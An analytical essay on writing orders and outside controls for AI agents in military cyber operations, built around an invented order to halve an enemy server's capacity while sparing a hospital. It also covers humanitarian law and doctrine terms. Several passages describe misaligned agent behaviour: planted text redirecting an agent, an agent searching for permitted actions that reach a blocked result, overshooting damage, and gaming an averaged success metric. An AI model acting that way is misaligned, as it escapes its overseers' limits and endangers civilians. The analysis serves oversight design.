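Software outside the model can limit what an agent does, however the model interprets its orders. REGARD works this way, and AgenticRei applies the idea to language-model agents. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call and extracts who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A separate program compares these with the policy and either lets the call through or returns a refusal. The model has no part in the decision, and a timeout or internal error counts as a refusal. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a check took less than 10 milliseconds. The system is a prototype, and Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to agents in production use.

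Security staff would write such a policy in a company, while in an armed force technical staff would presumably write it from the ROE and the legal adviser's conditions. For the logistics order, they might allow the agent to connect to the server's address, to lower the server's message capacity to no less than 50% between 02:00 and 08:00, and to send reports to headquarters. The software would block everything else. Text planted in the enemy's network can't change these settings, but an agent whose action is blocked can still look for a permitted one with the same result.

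The hospital limit concerns consequences, but the software checks only actions, so it could permit a reduction that slows a hospital system on the same physical machine. Oktenli describes a related problem, in which a sequence of steps can cause harm even if each step is acceptable on its own. A check on single steps misses this harm.

A gate of this kind also can't make the agent act. AgenticRei partly solves this by attaching duties to permissions. For example, it can let an agent install software on condition that it notifies the head of security by a deadline, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. A policy writer can also waive a duty in set circumstances, which might suit an operation where reporting could expose the agent. But AgenticRei delivers the duty as text added to the tool's result, so the model receives it as another written instruction.

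Where the gate runs also matters. A company can keep it on its own machines, but the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE tool is supposed to produce versions of itself for other devices, and each version would have to carry the gate onto a machine that the enemy controls. Oktenli suggests anchoring the check in hardware that the AI system can't control. This makes sense for a drone, but an attacker can't install trusted hardware in an enemy's server.

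### Combining the forms

Each form loses something different, so there is a good case for combining several. Oktenli would keep safeguards inside the model as a first layer and put the binding check outside it. For the logistics order, the agent could read the full text to learn the purpose, while closed-world permissions confined its changes to one server. Earlier training could make it more likely to report and to stop when in doubt, and the staff could check a formal mission plan before launch. One layer can then catch another's failure. If planted text led the agent to infer that the commander wanted a second server disabled, the outside check would still block the action.

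The main objection is that the layers can contradict one another even when each is a fair translation of the order. Suppose the permission to change the server expires at 08:00, and at 07:50 the agent starts a restoration that takes fifteen minutes. The gate stops the agent before it finishes, and the enemy's network doesn't return to normal as the commander wanted. Applying the strictest rule, as REGARD does, guarantees this result. That principle suits cases where acting is dangerous, but here the harm comes from stopping the agent partway. In AgenticRei, an author could give restoration its own permission with priority over the time limit, if they had foreseen the conflict. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved such conflicts.

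The standby server creates a different conflict. The agent knows the purpose of its order and may reasonably conclude that it should follow the brigade's traffic to the new machine, but the gate will block it. This refusal is right because nobody has cleared that machine as a target. However, it also removes the initiative that the U.S. Army expects of subordinates when their orders no longer make sense, since a gate can't distinguish good initiative from a mistake. Losing that initiative seems justified because a hospital is on the same provider. But the agent then needs an instruction for what to do after a refusal. Otherwise, a model with a strong tendency to finish its tasks may look for gaps in its permissions.

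Conflicts between the layers are likely because different people write them. An officer writes the order, a logician writes the rules, a company's engineers design the reward, and technical staff set the permissions. Formal tools can find a contradiction between two rules, but they can't compare a rule with a sentence the model will interpret during the operation or with a tendency trained into its weights. To find those conflicts, the staff would have to run the agent on a test network with every layer active, and none of these researchers reports having done so with an intrusion agent.

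## What does the law require of a cyber operation, and where is it unsettled?

Staff can't write an agent's rules until they know which limits the law sets. In an armed conflict, most of these limits come from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The main rules still bind the United States because they are also customary law, which applies to every state, as Biggio and Kastelic (2026) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute.

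These rules are worded fairly clearly, but most of them apply only to "attacks", and states disagree about which cyber operations are attacks.

### The rules for attacks

Under the principle of distinction (Articles 48 and 52), armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The brigade's logistics server should meet both conditions while the withdrawal is under way. If the last unit crosses at 05:00, however, the advantage of continuing for three more hours is harder to identify, so the lack of an instruction in the order on whether to continue may be a legal gap as well as a military one.

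Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the treaty requires. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware that deletes data and spreads uncontrollably through a data centre. A tool like ECHOTRIBBLE, which is supposed to produce versions of itself for other devices, would need a firm limit on where those versions could go.

Under the principle of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)), an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". Lesser harm is lawful, as the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre points out in its guidance on collateral damage (CICDE, 2014).

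The logistics order forbids any harm to the hospital's services, which is stricter than proportionality alone, under which a commander might accept a brief slowdown to protect a whole force. A language model was probably trained on many texts about proportionality, and it might weigh the slowdown against the military benefit itself unless its tasking states that the hospital limit is absolute.

Under the precautions in Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances allow. They may not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm, and they must cancel or suspend one if this becomes apparent later. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers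 civilians least.

Verification is harder in a network than on the ground. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy note that a server or network address often has no clear visible link to its users (*CyCon 2025 Series*, Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025). Tools that disguise where traffic comes from make it even harder to connect a machine to a particular military unit. For the logistics order, staff might verify the brigade's server in the afternoon and be unable to tell by 02:00 whether the brigade still uses it.

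Article 57 opens with a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all "military operations". Lawyers dispute how much this adds. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, report that some read it as an aspiration, or as limited to attacks because the article is titled "Precautions in attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it binding in its own right. The United Kingdom applies it even to troop movements and tells commanders to reduce the effect on civilians as far as possible. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* mentions constant care only as something other states have agreed to.

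### When a cyber operation is an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers usually take violence to mean violent consequences, so an operation can qualify even if nobody fires a shot. This definition is hard to apply to cyber operations because few known ones have caused physical harm, while far more have stopped something from working.

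In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja arranges the possible answers on a scale. The view at one end is that cyber operations are never attacks, because they involve no violence in themselves. Nobody defends this view publicly, but Liivoja suspects it may have silent supporters. The other four positions all have some support among states and experts. The table applies these four to three possible outcomes of the logistics order. No state has ruled on such a case, so the table's answers are inferred from the wording of each position.

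| An operation is an attack if planners expect... | Brigade's server at half capacity until 08:00 | Hospital's records system offline for an hour | Hospital's records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. injury, death or physical damage | No | Only if patients could foreseeably come to harm | Only if patients could foreseeably come to harm |
| 2. or a loss of function that requires new physical parts | No | As above | As above |
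| 3. or a disabled system, even without damage | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if the system can't work without them |
| 4. or corrupted or destroyed data | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which is influential although no state has formally endorsed it, adopted the first position. An international group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. All of them accepted the first position, and most also accepted the second, which treats the need to replace parts as damage. A minority favoured the third. The ICRC also takes the third position, so it would treat an operation that disables its target by cyber means alone as an attack.

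Biggio and Kastelic count 24 states that have mentioned the term "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Six require something close to physical harm, twelve take a broader view and six leave the matter open. Israel, among the strictest, counts a loss of function as an attack only if it is part of a chain leading to physical damage, as when an operation cuts the power at a military airfield and an aircraft crashes. Japan gives loss of function at a medical institution as an example of an attack. Costa Rica would include ransomware that encrypts data.

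These counts are approximate because some positions are vague. Biggio and Kastelic place Australia among the restrictive states, but Bobenrieth and Watts find its position ambiguous. Australia says only that a cyber operation is an attack if it reaches the same threshold as a physical attack.

Allies also disagree on this. France considers an operation an attack if the target no longer provides its intended service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible. Under the US manual, operations with only reversible or temporary effects are not attacks. If the hospital's records system went down for an hour and nobody expected patients to be hurt, a French legal adviser would apply the full rules on attacks and an American one might not. According to Bobenrieth and Watts, NATO could not address the issue in a recent joint publication because its members didn't agree.

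The US position is also uncertain. *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a Lieber Institute panel report by Bobenrieth, notes that the manual borrows its test from a different area of law, the rules on when a state may resort to force at all. The test is whether the same effects, caused by physical means, would count as a use of force. It's hard to say what the physical equivalent of a server running at half speed would be.

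Ukraine's defence ministry has been drafting a Green Paper to give its forces a single reference on these questions. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, describes it in another post in the *CyCon 2026 Series*. The paper adopts the second position, which Liivoja's account shows is much the same as the view the Tallinn majority already held, though the paper presents it as a compromise between that view and a broader reading.

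Zavorotko applies this threshold to the December 2023 cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost service for two days, and some air-raid alerts failed. She concludes that it was plausibly an "attack", but this depends on whether Kyivstar had to replace equipment or people were harmed, and the effects she lists don't settle either point. The case shows a weakness in the second position, because a huge disruption may fall below the threshold if engineers can repair it with software. On the Russian side, Kozyulin (2026), in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, likewise finds no well-established criteria for an "attack".

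### What applies below the threshold

A cyber operation that isn't an attack is still subject to some law, though states and lawyers disagree about how much. Biggio and Kastelic say it must still target military objectives, while the US manual allows it to target civilians or civilian objects if militarily necessary. Special protections, such as those for medical services, may also apply, so staff can't ignore the effects on a hospital just because they have classified the operation as less than an attack.

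The Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, may also apply. Bobenrieth and Watts argue that temporarily denying an enemy access to its own systems could reasonably count as seizure. If so, even a mild operation might have to meet a demanding test of necessity, because "imperative" may mean that no other option would bring a similar advantage. They add that nobody has settled what control over property means in a network, or which intangible things are property.

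Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the consequences with two allied states that use the same AI-driven malware. The malware disables several enemy systems, and civilians suffer severely as a result. State A considers the operation an attack, so it must apply the full rules. State B doesn't, so it need only take constant care to spare civilians and follow whatever other rules it accepts. Pouw and Pijpers fear that this encourages states to design operations that stay just under the threshold of an attack.

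Someone writing an agent's tasking can avoid much of this dispute by applying the rules on attacks to every cyber effect. Bobenrieth and Watts warn that treating these rules as legally binding outside attacks risks "profound legal error", but a commander can adopt them as policy, since ROE may be stricter than the law. The force then gives up some lawful options, but this seems a small loss for the logistics order because the commander has already forbidden harm to the hospital.

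### Whether data is an object

The rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether the word includes data. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it doesn't, because data is intangible. Biggio and Kastelic found eleven states that have addressed the question. Seven count at least some data as an object, two (Israel and Denmark) don't, and two think it needs more study. Even Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical objects.

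Suppose the agent deletes ten years of the hospital's archived scans that no current patient needs. When the commander weighs civilian harm, this loss counts only if the law treats data as an object. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but argues that excluding essential civilian data, including medical records, bank accounts and election lists, would leave an important gap in protection.

At a November 2025 workshop on AI, cyber operations and international law, held by the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy, participants discussed whether to protect only essential data. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), which describes the discussion, calls this approach impractical because it is hard to determine when data stops being essential and so loses its protection. Other experts separate "process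 data", such as an AI model, from "content data", such as the material used to train it. Neither distinction would be easy for an agent to apply to files it has never seen.

Treating data as an object also changes what an attacker may target. Biggio and Kastelic consider a data centre used by the military. If data isn't an object, only the computers and the building can be military objectives. If data is an object, the military's data can also be a military objective, while civilian data on the same computers remains protected. An attacker might then have to limit the operation to the military data if this would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

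The simplest solution for the logistics order is to protect all data at the hosting provider, including the brigade's. The agent has no reason to delete anything, because the task is to reduce the server's capacity and the end state requires the enemy's network to work as before.

### Systems with military and civilian users

Lawyers call a system "dual-use" if soldiers and civilians both rely on it. Military use can turn a civilian system into a military objective, but harm to its civilian users still counts in the proportionality assessment. Much cyber infrastructure is dual-use, and Pouw and Pijpers point out that a system's function is often hidden or changes over time.

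The legal assessment depends heavily on how finely the attacker divides the system. The hosting provider's building contains many physical machines, and one machine may run separate virtual servers for several customers. If the brigade and the hospital each rent a virtual server on the same machine, "that server" could mean the brigade's virtual server or the whole machine. The tasking should name the smallest unit that will achieve the purpose, so that the agent doesn't have to decide. Even then, slowing one virtual server can slow the others on the same machine.

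An agent could avoid medical systems more easily if they were marked. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", the counterpart of the red cross painted on a hospital roof, and NATO's cyber defence centre tested it in a 2025 exercise. Liivoja reports that an attacker must be able to check for the emblem without revealing itself. Otherwise, a force that values secrecy would have a reason not to check.

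The emblem would cover only medical personnel and units that humanitarian law recognises, so it would exclude some hospitals and much health data. Units could also switch it off if displaying it became dangerous. An agent that finds no emblem therefore can't conclude that a system is safe to change.

### Estimating collateral damage

Armed forces have a standard routine for predicting civilian harm from physical weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the US version. Regional commands keep no-strike lists of protected places, such as hospitals, religious sites and schools. Intelligence agencies record each place's function, location and outline in a shared database, and a medical intelligence centre maintains the data on health facilities.

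Analysts then estimate the harm that a strike would cause outside its target. The method relies on tables that give each weapon's "collateral effects radius", roughly the distance within which it may harm people or objects that nobody aimed at. It has five levels, from an initial check to an estimate of casualties based on population density. At the higher levels, analysts consider the choice of weapon and ways to reduce its effects. The result informs the commander's judgment of proportionality but doesn't replace it.

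Specialists can measure a bomb's damage radius in advance and publish it in a table, because the effects of an explosion weaken with distance and the radius is much the same in one town as in another. The effects of a cyber operation spread along dependencies, where one system needs another to function. An attack on a brigade's server may leave a shop's website on the next machine unaffected while a hospital 40 kilometres away loses its records, because the hospital and the brigade use the same storage system. Any radius around the server that included the hospital would also include the shop.

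The attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 showed how far such effects can reach. Hours before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia disabled modems on a network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Zavorotko writes that nearly 9,000 subscribers of a French internet provider lost their connection and that a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Ukrainian officials say the attack had no tactical impact on their forces. The legal test for proportionality concerns the advantage the attacker expected, so this doesn't by itself prove the attack disproportionate. But Zavorotko considers the attack a clear violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

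No-strike lists have a similar limitation when they record places on a map. The list may outline the building of the hospital in the logistics order perfectly but not show where the hospital rents its servers. Zavorotko gives the example of an air-raid warning system "three hops down the same network" from a military target. An analyst would need a map of dependencies to find it, and even the network's owner may not have one. The map can also go out of date within minutes if a hosting provider moves a customer to another machine.

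The US instruction has a separate appendix for "information related capabilities", a category that includes cyber tools, so the Joint Chiefs evidently thought these capabilities needed their own guidance. *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, which draws on interviews with commanders and fieldwork in military exercises, found that military planners lacked methods for assessing the effects of cyber operations. It proposes estimating military advantage, collateral damage and military disadvantage. A bomb's radius doesn't capture the last of these. Larsson's (2025) systematic review, *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*, identifies several frameworks and methods that apply to the problem. Planners have methods to choose from, but each requires information about the target network that they may not have.

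The staff could start with the services the hospital needs to keep running and trace each one back to the provider's systems. If they can't trace a service, they should state in the tasking that they have no estimate of harm, because an agent might otherwise read a missing warning as evidence that the hospital is safe.

### Operations outside armed conflict

Pouw and Pijpers think most offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law doesn't apply and states must follow human rights law and the general rules of international law. Sovereignty and non-intervention are especially relevant among those general rules. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory, including the computers there, and non-intervention forbids states from coercing one another in matters each is entitled to decide for itself.

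How these rules apply to cyber operations is also unsettled. Some states hold that an intrusion can violate sovereignty in itself. The United Kingdom disagrees and regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules. More states accept the rule of non-intervention, but they have no precise test for when a disruption becomes coercive. Visible Ukraine's *Cyberattacks on Ukraine's Mobile Network* likens disabling communication networks to a prohibited intervention, though this is an argument by analogy.

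The logistics order takes place during a war, so humanitarian law governs the operation against the enemy. But the order doesn't include the location of the hosting provider's machines. If they are in a neutral country, the operation also raises the question of that country's sovereignty, and an agent that follows the brigade's traffic to a standby server could cross a border without detecting it. The authorised scope should therefore list the permitted countries as well as the systems.

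An operation also needs permission from the attacker's own government. Bobenrieth and Watts report that the US president approves offensive cyber operations unless he has delegated approval of specific ones to the defence secretary. Most states appear to keep this authority at a similarly high level. The commander who wrote the logistics order may be able to shell the brigade's supply depot but need approval from the capital to slow its server. Bobenrieth and Watts expect governments to delegate more authority in a large war, when communications may fail and headquarters must disperse to survive. Junior legal advisers would then have to answer legal questions that specialists have not settled.

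### Whether AI changes how the law applies

The workshop on 12 and 13 November 2025 brought together legal scholars, some with operational or technical experience. On its second day, Anthropic published its account of the GTG-1002 campaign. The participants agreed that AI could make cyber operations harder to detect, larger and available to more actors, but disagreed about whether this created new legal problems. Some expected operations using AI to have the same kinds of effects as earlier ones, so existing law would generally suffice. Others replied that the technology was changing too fast to predict its consequences, and that lawyers should revisit their conclusions as it developed.

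The published conclusion matches the first group's view that there is no difference in kind that would challenge existing law. The Lieber Institute's panel had reached a similar view two months earlier. Because the legal test for an attack concerns consequences, the panel thought it might not matter whether AI had helped to cause them. This reasoning is persuasive for the definition of an attack, but proportionality and precautions depend on what people can foresee, and effects are harder to foresee when the tool chooses its own steps.

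The workshop's main practical worry was that a commander acting in good faith may struggle to judge whether it is reasonable, and therefore lawful, to rely on an AI tool in a particular situation. Commanders have always had to make such judgments, but they can usually reduce their doubts by asking for more information. With AI tools, that information may not exist, because the available tests often can't provide much more certainty. The participants suggested consulting an engineer who works alongside the unit and monitors the system, though the engineer would face the same limits on testing.

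On a common reading of the law, fewer precautions are feasible in a fast operation, so acting on an AI system's output without checking it may sometimes be reasonable. But the workshop report also records concerns that speed makes overreliance more likely, with people acting on unchecked output because the decision process is automated rather than because time is short. An attacker who chooses when to start often has time to check. In the logistics order, the agent might act within seconds after 02:00, but the staff can use the hours before then to trace the hospital's dependencies. If they can't finish in time, the commander can limit the tasking to actions whose effects on the hospital the staff have assessed.

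## What do deny, degrade, disrupt and destroy tell an agent to do?

Military orders describe cyber effects with a small set of verbs, which armed forces define more precisely than everyday English does. An agent could still follow a definition exactly and produce a result the commander didn't want, because the definitions leave several decisions to whoever writes the order.

### The official definitions

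The US military defines these terms in *JP 3-12*, its joint doctrine for cyber operations. The June 2018 edition appears to be the latest public one. It uses "deny" as the general term for stopping an adversary from reaching, running or relying on a target function, to an extent and for a period that the order sets. To degrade a target is to deny part of it, at a level the order gives as a percentage of capacity. To disrupt it is to deny all of it temporarily, normally with set start and stop times. To destroy it is to deny all of it irreparably.

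Degrade, disrupt and destroy differ in how much of a function the target loses and for how long. In the doctrine, disruption is 100% degradation. Destruction is defined relative to the length of the conflict, since an enemy with enough time and resources can rebuild many targets. If the brigade needs three months to replace its server, the server is destroyed in a war that ends after two months but only disrupted in one that lasts two years, and the person writing the order can't know how long the war will last.

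Neither measure fits "manipulate", which in the US definition means controlling or changing an adversary's information or systems to cause a loss in the physical world. The network may seem to work normally until that loss appears. For example, if the brigade's delivery schedule shows the wrong times, the server still handles every message, but the trucks leave late. A percentage of capacity can't describe this effect, so the order has to state which information may become false and by how much.

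NATO's *AJP-3.20*, from January 2020, defines degrade, disrupt and destroy in nearly the same words as US doctrine, but its definition of "degrade" covers performance as well as capacity, so it clearly includes a server that handles every message slowly. Its definition of "manipulate" requires only a change that supports the commander's objectives, with no physical loss. NATO also lists copying data as an effect, whereas US doctrine treats collecting information as "exploitation", separate from attack. An agent with permission to "create effects" might therefore be allowed to copy files under NATO doctrine but not under US doctrine.

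The percentages are also easy to misread. Both doctrines describe a complete outage as degradation at 100%, so the percentage is the share of capacity that the target loses. "Degrade to 30%" therefore leaves the target with 70%, though most people would take it to mean that 30% remains. The logistics order avoids this problem only because it specifies half, which gives the same result under either reading.

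### The logistics order in numbers

Suppose the brigade's server can handle 1,200 messages an hour and the brigade sends about 300 an hour on a quiet night. Halving the capacity leaves 600, so every message still gets through. If the agent took "half" to mean half of the actual traffic, it would have to cut the capacity to 150 messages an hour, a reduction of 87.5%.

The order's phrase "message capacity" and its purpose both support the first reading. Traffic will probably jump when the brigade discovers the withdrawal, and a limit of 600 will then start to slow the resupply.

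No agent can hold a working server at exactly half capacity, so the staff need to set a range. They might allow a loss of between 45% and 55%, which leaves 540 to 660 messages an hour. The outside software that checks the agent's actions must allow the same range. If it stopped the agent from going below 50% of capacity while the tasking required a loss of at least 50%, only a loss of exactly 50% would satisfy both.

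According to *JP 3-12*, offensive missions require careful thought about measurable objectives. The table shows one way to write such objectives, using the logistics order and three invented variants.

| | Degrade | Disrupt | Destroy | Manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function affected | Brigade's logistics messages | Brigade's logistics messages | Brigade's logistics messages | Accuracy of the brigade's delivery schedule |
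| Lowest and highest permitted loss | 45% and 55% of capacity | 100% of capacity | 100% of capacity | Times 2 to 4 hours wrong, no messages lost |
| Start | 02:00 | 02:00 | 02:00 | 02:00 |
| Duration | Six hours | Six hours | Rest of the conflict | Six hours |
| Reversibility | Full capacity returns by 08:00 without the brigade's help | Full capacity returns by 08:00 without the brigade's help | None expected | Correct times return by 08:00 |
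| Permitted side effects | Delays to the brigade's own messages | Delays to the brigade's own messages | Loss of the brigade's stored messages | Late military deliveries |
| Evidence of success | Capacity of 540 to 660 messages an hour in every five-minute period | No messages get through until restoration begins | Repairs fail to bring the service back | Trucks leave 2 to 4 hours late |

"Deny" has no column because it leaves both the amount and the time open until the order supplies them. US doctrine requires a level for "degrade" but makes the time optional, so "degrade the server by 50%" is a proper order even though it sets no end time.

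The five-minute period prevents a misleading average. Without it, an agent could shut the server down from 02:00 to 05:00, leave it alone from 05:00 to 08:00, and report an average loss of 50%, even though the brigade would have full capacity for the last three hours of the withdrawal.

### Why an order needs an upper limit

A destroyed server also satisfies an instruction to "reduce capacity by at least half", since it has lost all its capacity. The logistics order doesn't contain the words "at least", but someone turning it into a test could easily add them, because checking a number against a threshold is simpler than checking that it stays within a range.

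The doctrine's own example of a measure has the same weakness. *JP 3-12* suggests "a meaningful reduction in the throughput of enemy data traffic" as a sign that an attack is working, but destroying the enemy's server would also produce that reduction.

An agent given only a minimum level of damage might overshoot it to allow for error in its own estimates. If the minimum is a 50% loss and the agent can only estimate the loss to within ten percentage points, aiming for 50% could leave the actual loss at 40% and fail the test, while aiming for 80% would pass comfortably. The commander gets no warning that the agent is using extra damage as a safety margin.

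The logistics order needs an upper limit for a military reason as well as to protect the hospital. Users may put up with a slow server for hours before they suspect an attack, but if the server stopped working, the brigade's technicians would probably switch to a standby machine within minutes. The order also needs an earliest start and a latest end for the effect. An effect that starts at 01:40 could alert the brigade before the withdrawal begins, and one that lasts past 08:00 violates the end state.

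The staff should also decide what the agent does if it can't stay inside the range. Suppose it can reduce capacity by 30% or 70%, but nothing in between. A 30% loss leaves 840 messages an hour, which would still cause delays if the brigade tried to send 1,000. A 70% loss would slow the brigade much more, but it would be easier to notice and more likely to harm someone else. The commander would probably prefer the smaller effect, but the agent can't infer this from "by half".

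### Who ends a temporary effect

"Temporary" means that an effect ends, but does not specify who ends it. *JP 3-12* calls an effect "operator reversible" if the attacker's side can recall or terminate it, or recover the target. With other effects, recovery may depend on the victim. *JP 3-12* links operator reversible effects to a lower risk of undesired consequences, including discovery and retaliation.

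A server that the brigade has to repair could be back in an hour if a technician is awake and has a working backup, or in two days if the technician has moved with the brigade or the backup has failed. Planners might call either outcome a disruption and expect it to be short, but the agent would have no control over whether the server was working by 08:00.

An effect can also stop being reversible during the operation. According to the doctrine, an attacker may lose access at any time if someone changes how the network is set up. If the brigade made such a change at 07:00 and cut off the agent, only the brigade could end an effect that the agent could have reversed at 02:00. For the logistics order, the safest effect is one that expires at 08:00 even if the agent can no longer reach the server. The staff should test that expiry before launch rather than accept the label "reversible" as proof.

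NATO notes that forces can design effects to be temporary or irreversible, and may be able to leave that choice until after deployment. This flexibility could help a commander whose plans change. But an agent can then produce either result with the same tool, so the tasking has to state which one the agent may choose.

Even if the agent restores capacity on time, the network may not return to normal right away. Suppose the brigade discovers the withdrawal at 03:00 and starts sending 1,000 messages an hour. The server can handle only 600, so the queue grows by 400 an hour and reaches 2,000 messages by 08:00. The agent then restores the full capacity of 1,200 messages an hour. If the brigade keeps sending 1,000 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 200 an hour, and the last delayed message gets through at about 18:00.

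Capacity is back on time, but the brigade's messages stay late for another ten hours. Whether the agent has met the end state depends on whether "working as it did before" refers to the machine or the service it provides. If the commander means the service, the agent must begin restoring capacity well before 08:00, and the brigade gets faster messages during the last part of the withdrawal. The commander has to choose between restoring the service on time and delaying messages throughout the withdrawal, because the order as written may not allow both.

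### When the effect spreads

An effect can stay within its limits on the server and still spread to services that depend on that server. *JP 3-12* warns that several effects can also combine to produce results nobody foresaw.

Suppose the brigade also uses its logistics server to arrange its fuel deliveries for the hospital's generators. At 02:00, the server receives 300 messages an hour and can handle 600, so fuel requests arrive without delay. The brigade's traffic jumps at 03:00, and by 06:00, 1,200 messages are waiting and a new fuel request takes two hours to get through. The agent has touched only the server and kept the loss at 50% throughout. A check at the start would have found no harm to the hospital, because the harm comes from the brigade's reaction.

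"Act on that server only" therefore limits where the agent may act, but not where the effects may spread. The staff need a separate limit on the service they want to protect, such as "no message concerning the hospital may wait more than ten minutes". They must also give the agent a way to observe that delay or, if that isn't possible, reduce the permitted effect.

US doctrine allows orders or ROE to restrict operations to those likely to cause no or low collateral effects. An agent needs a number that defines "low", just as it needs one for "half".

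The staff can't forbid all effects from spreading, because spreading is often the purpose. American planners may affect a computer to start "carefully controlled cascading effects" that reach weapons or supply depots. In the logistics order, the commander wants slow messages to delay ammunition. The tasking should name the consequences the commander wants and those the agent must prevent, or the agent may treat the delay in ammunition as harm to avoid.

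### What ECHOTRIBBLE means by "neutralize"

The verb "neutralize", used for the Army's planned attack agent, can cover most of these outcomes. A public notice of 16 July 2026 asked companies for a tool that could identify and neutralize "threats or targets", according to Help Net Security. Tom's Hardware quotes the leaked documents' definition of neutralizing as "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

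"Completely" and "temporarily" aren't alternatives, because the first describes how much the target loses and the second describes for how long. A loss can be both, and US doctrine calls that disruption. Help Net Security paraphrases the wording as "permanently or temporarily", which makes more sense as a choice but may not be what the Army wrote. On either reading, an agent ordered to neutralize the brigade's server could switch it off for an hour or delete its contents and claim to have obeyed.

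The last part of the definition seems to separate the threat from the target, as if the threat were a hostile program and the target the machine it runs on. This distinction would suit defending one's own network, where staff want to delete the program and keep the machine. On an enemy's network, the threat could be the server itself, the messages on it or the brigade that uses it. NATO applies "neutralise" only to malicious code or activity and requires the result to be permanent, while the Army includes temporary effects. A NATO officer working with the Army could therefore take the word to exclude temporary effects.

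In the Army's defence, it wrote the definition to tell vendors what a tool should be able to do. A tool that can produce several effects is more useful than one limited to a single effect, and operators can still choose among them for each mission. Tom's Hardware reports that ARCYBER and its technology centre set the programme's operational requirements and rules of engagement, so they could use those to narrow what "neutralize" means. The risk arises if someone copies the word unchanged from the vendor requirement into a tasking.

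The programme's other requirements make this more serious. An agent that must finish quickly, report little and erase itself cannot easily hold a server at half capacity for six hours and then restore it, but it could delete something and leave at once. Unless the tasking rules out deletion, an agent that tries to meet all its requirements may therefore choose the most permanent effect.

### How to tell whether the effect was achieved

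*JP 3-12* separates measures of performance, which track whether a force completed its task, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the target or its surroundings changed as the commander wanted. For the logistics order, a measure of performance could be the server's capacity, and a measure of effectiveness could be when the brigade's supply trucks leave. The agent may observe the server's capacity, but tracking the trucks probably requires a drone or other intelligence. The doctrine recommends such outside evidence and gives the example of checking whether the lights are out after an attack on a power supply.

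A cut in capacity is also hard to verify. At 02:30 the server is still passing 300 messages an hour, whether its capacity is 600 or 1,200. The agent can't prove success from the traffic until the brigade tries to send more than 600 an hour. If the agent were tasked with producing a visible fall in traffic, it would have to cut capacity below 300, far outside the permitted range. The evidence the staff ask for can therefore change the effect the agent produces. The same problem arises when engineers score agents in training.

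A good measure for one order can mislead in another. The doctrine lists an enemy's move to a more easily intercepted means of communication as a possible sign of success, which would suit an operation to gather intelligence. In the logistics order, the same move could mean that the brigade has noticed the problem and is arranging its resupply by radio. The doctrine also mentions an unreachable network as a sign, but when the intended effect is 50%, this would suggest that the agent had gone too far or that the enemy had shut it out.

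Assessment starts before the operation because the staff need a baseline. If the brigade's server slows down every night for maintenance, staff who compare its capacity that night with its daytime capacity would credit the agent with a loss it didn't cause. The staff also need to keep checking temporary effects, since a server at half capacity at 03:00 may be back at full capacity by 04:00. An agent under ECHOTRIBBLE's reporting rules might detect this recovery but be unable to report it.

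### How much latitude to allow

Commanders may object that ranges, times and measures are the detailed orders that mission command is meant to avoid. They want to give a purpose and let the subordinate judge how large an effect it needs. The objection is partly valid for the logistics order, where the staff picked 50% before knowing how the brigade would react. An experienced operator who saw traffic jump to 1,000 messages an hour might want to cut capacity further.

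The limits in the table describe the results the commander will accept, and the agent can choose any permitted way to reach them. When a verb has no limits, the agent decides which results are acceptable.

That wider delegation is reasonable when the commander would accept every result the verb allows. If an enemy weapons computer serves no civilians, has no connection to anything that does, and has no future use to either side, the commander may not care whether it stops for a day or forever, and "neutralize" would be an adequate order. But the staff must know these facts in advance, and they often won't know them in an unfamiliar network.

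According to NATO, preparation also takes longer when a specific effect or collateral damage matters, and it can take much longer than with traditional weapons. A commander with one hour to act may have to accept a wide range of loss or not run the operation. The US doctrine adds that cyber tools depend on assumptions about the target, such as which software it runs, and that the risk grows when intelligence can't confirm them. If the staff don't know whether the agent can keep a loss between 45% and 55%, putting those figures in the order doesn't ensure that it can.

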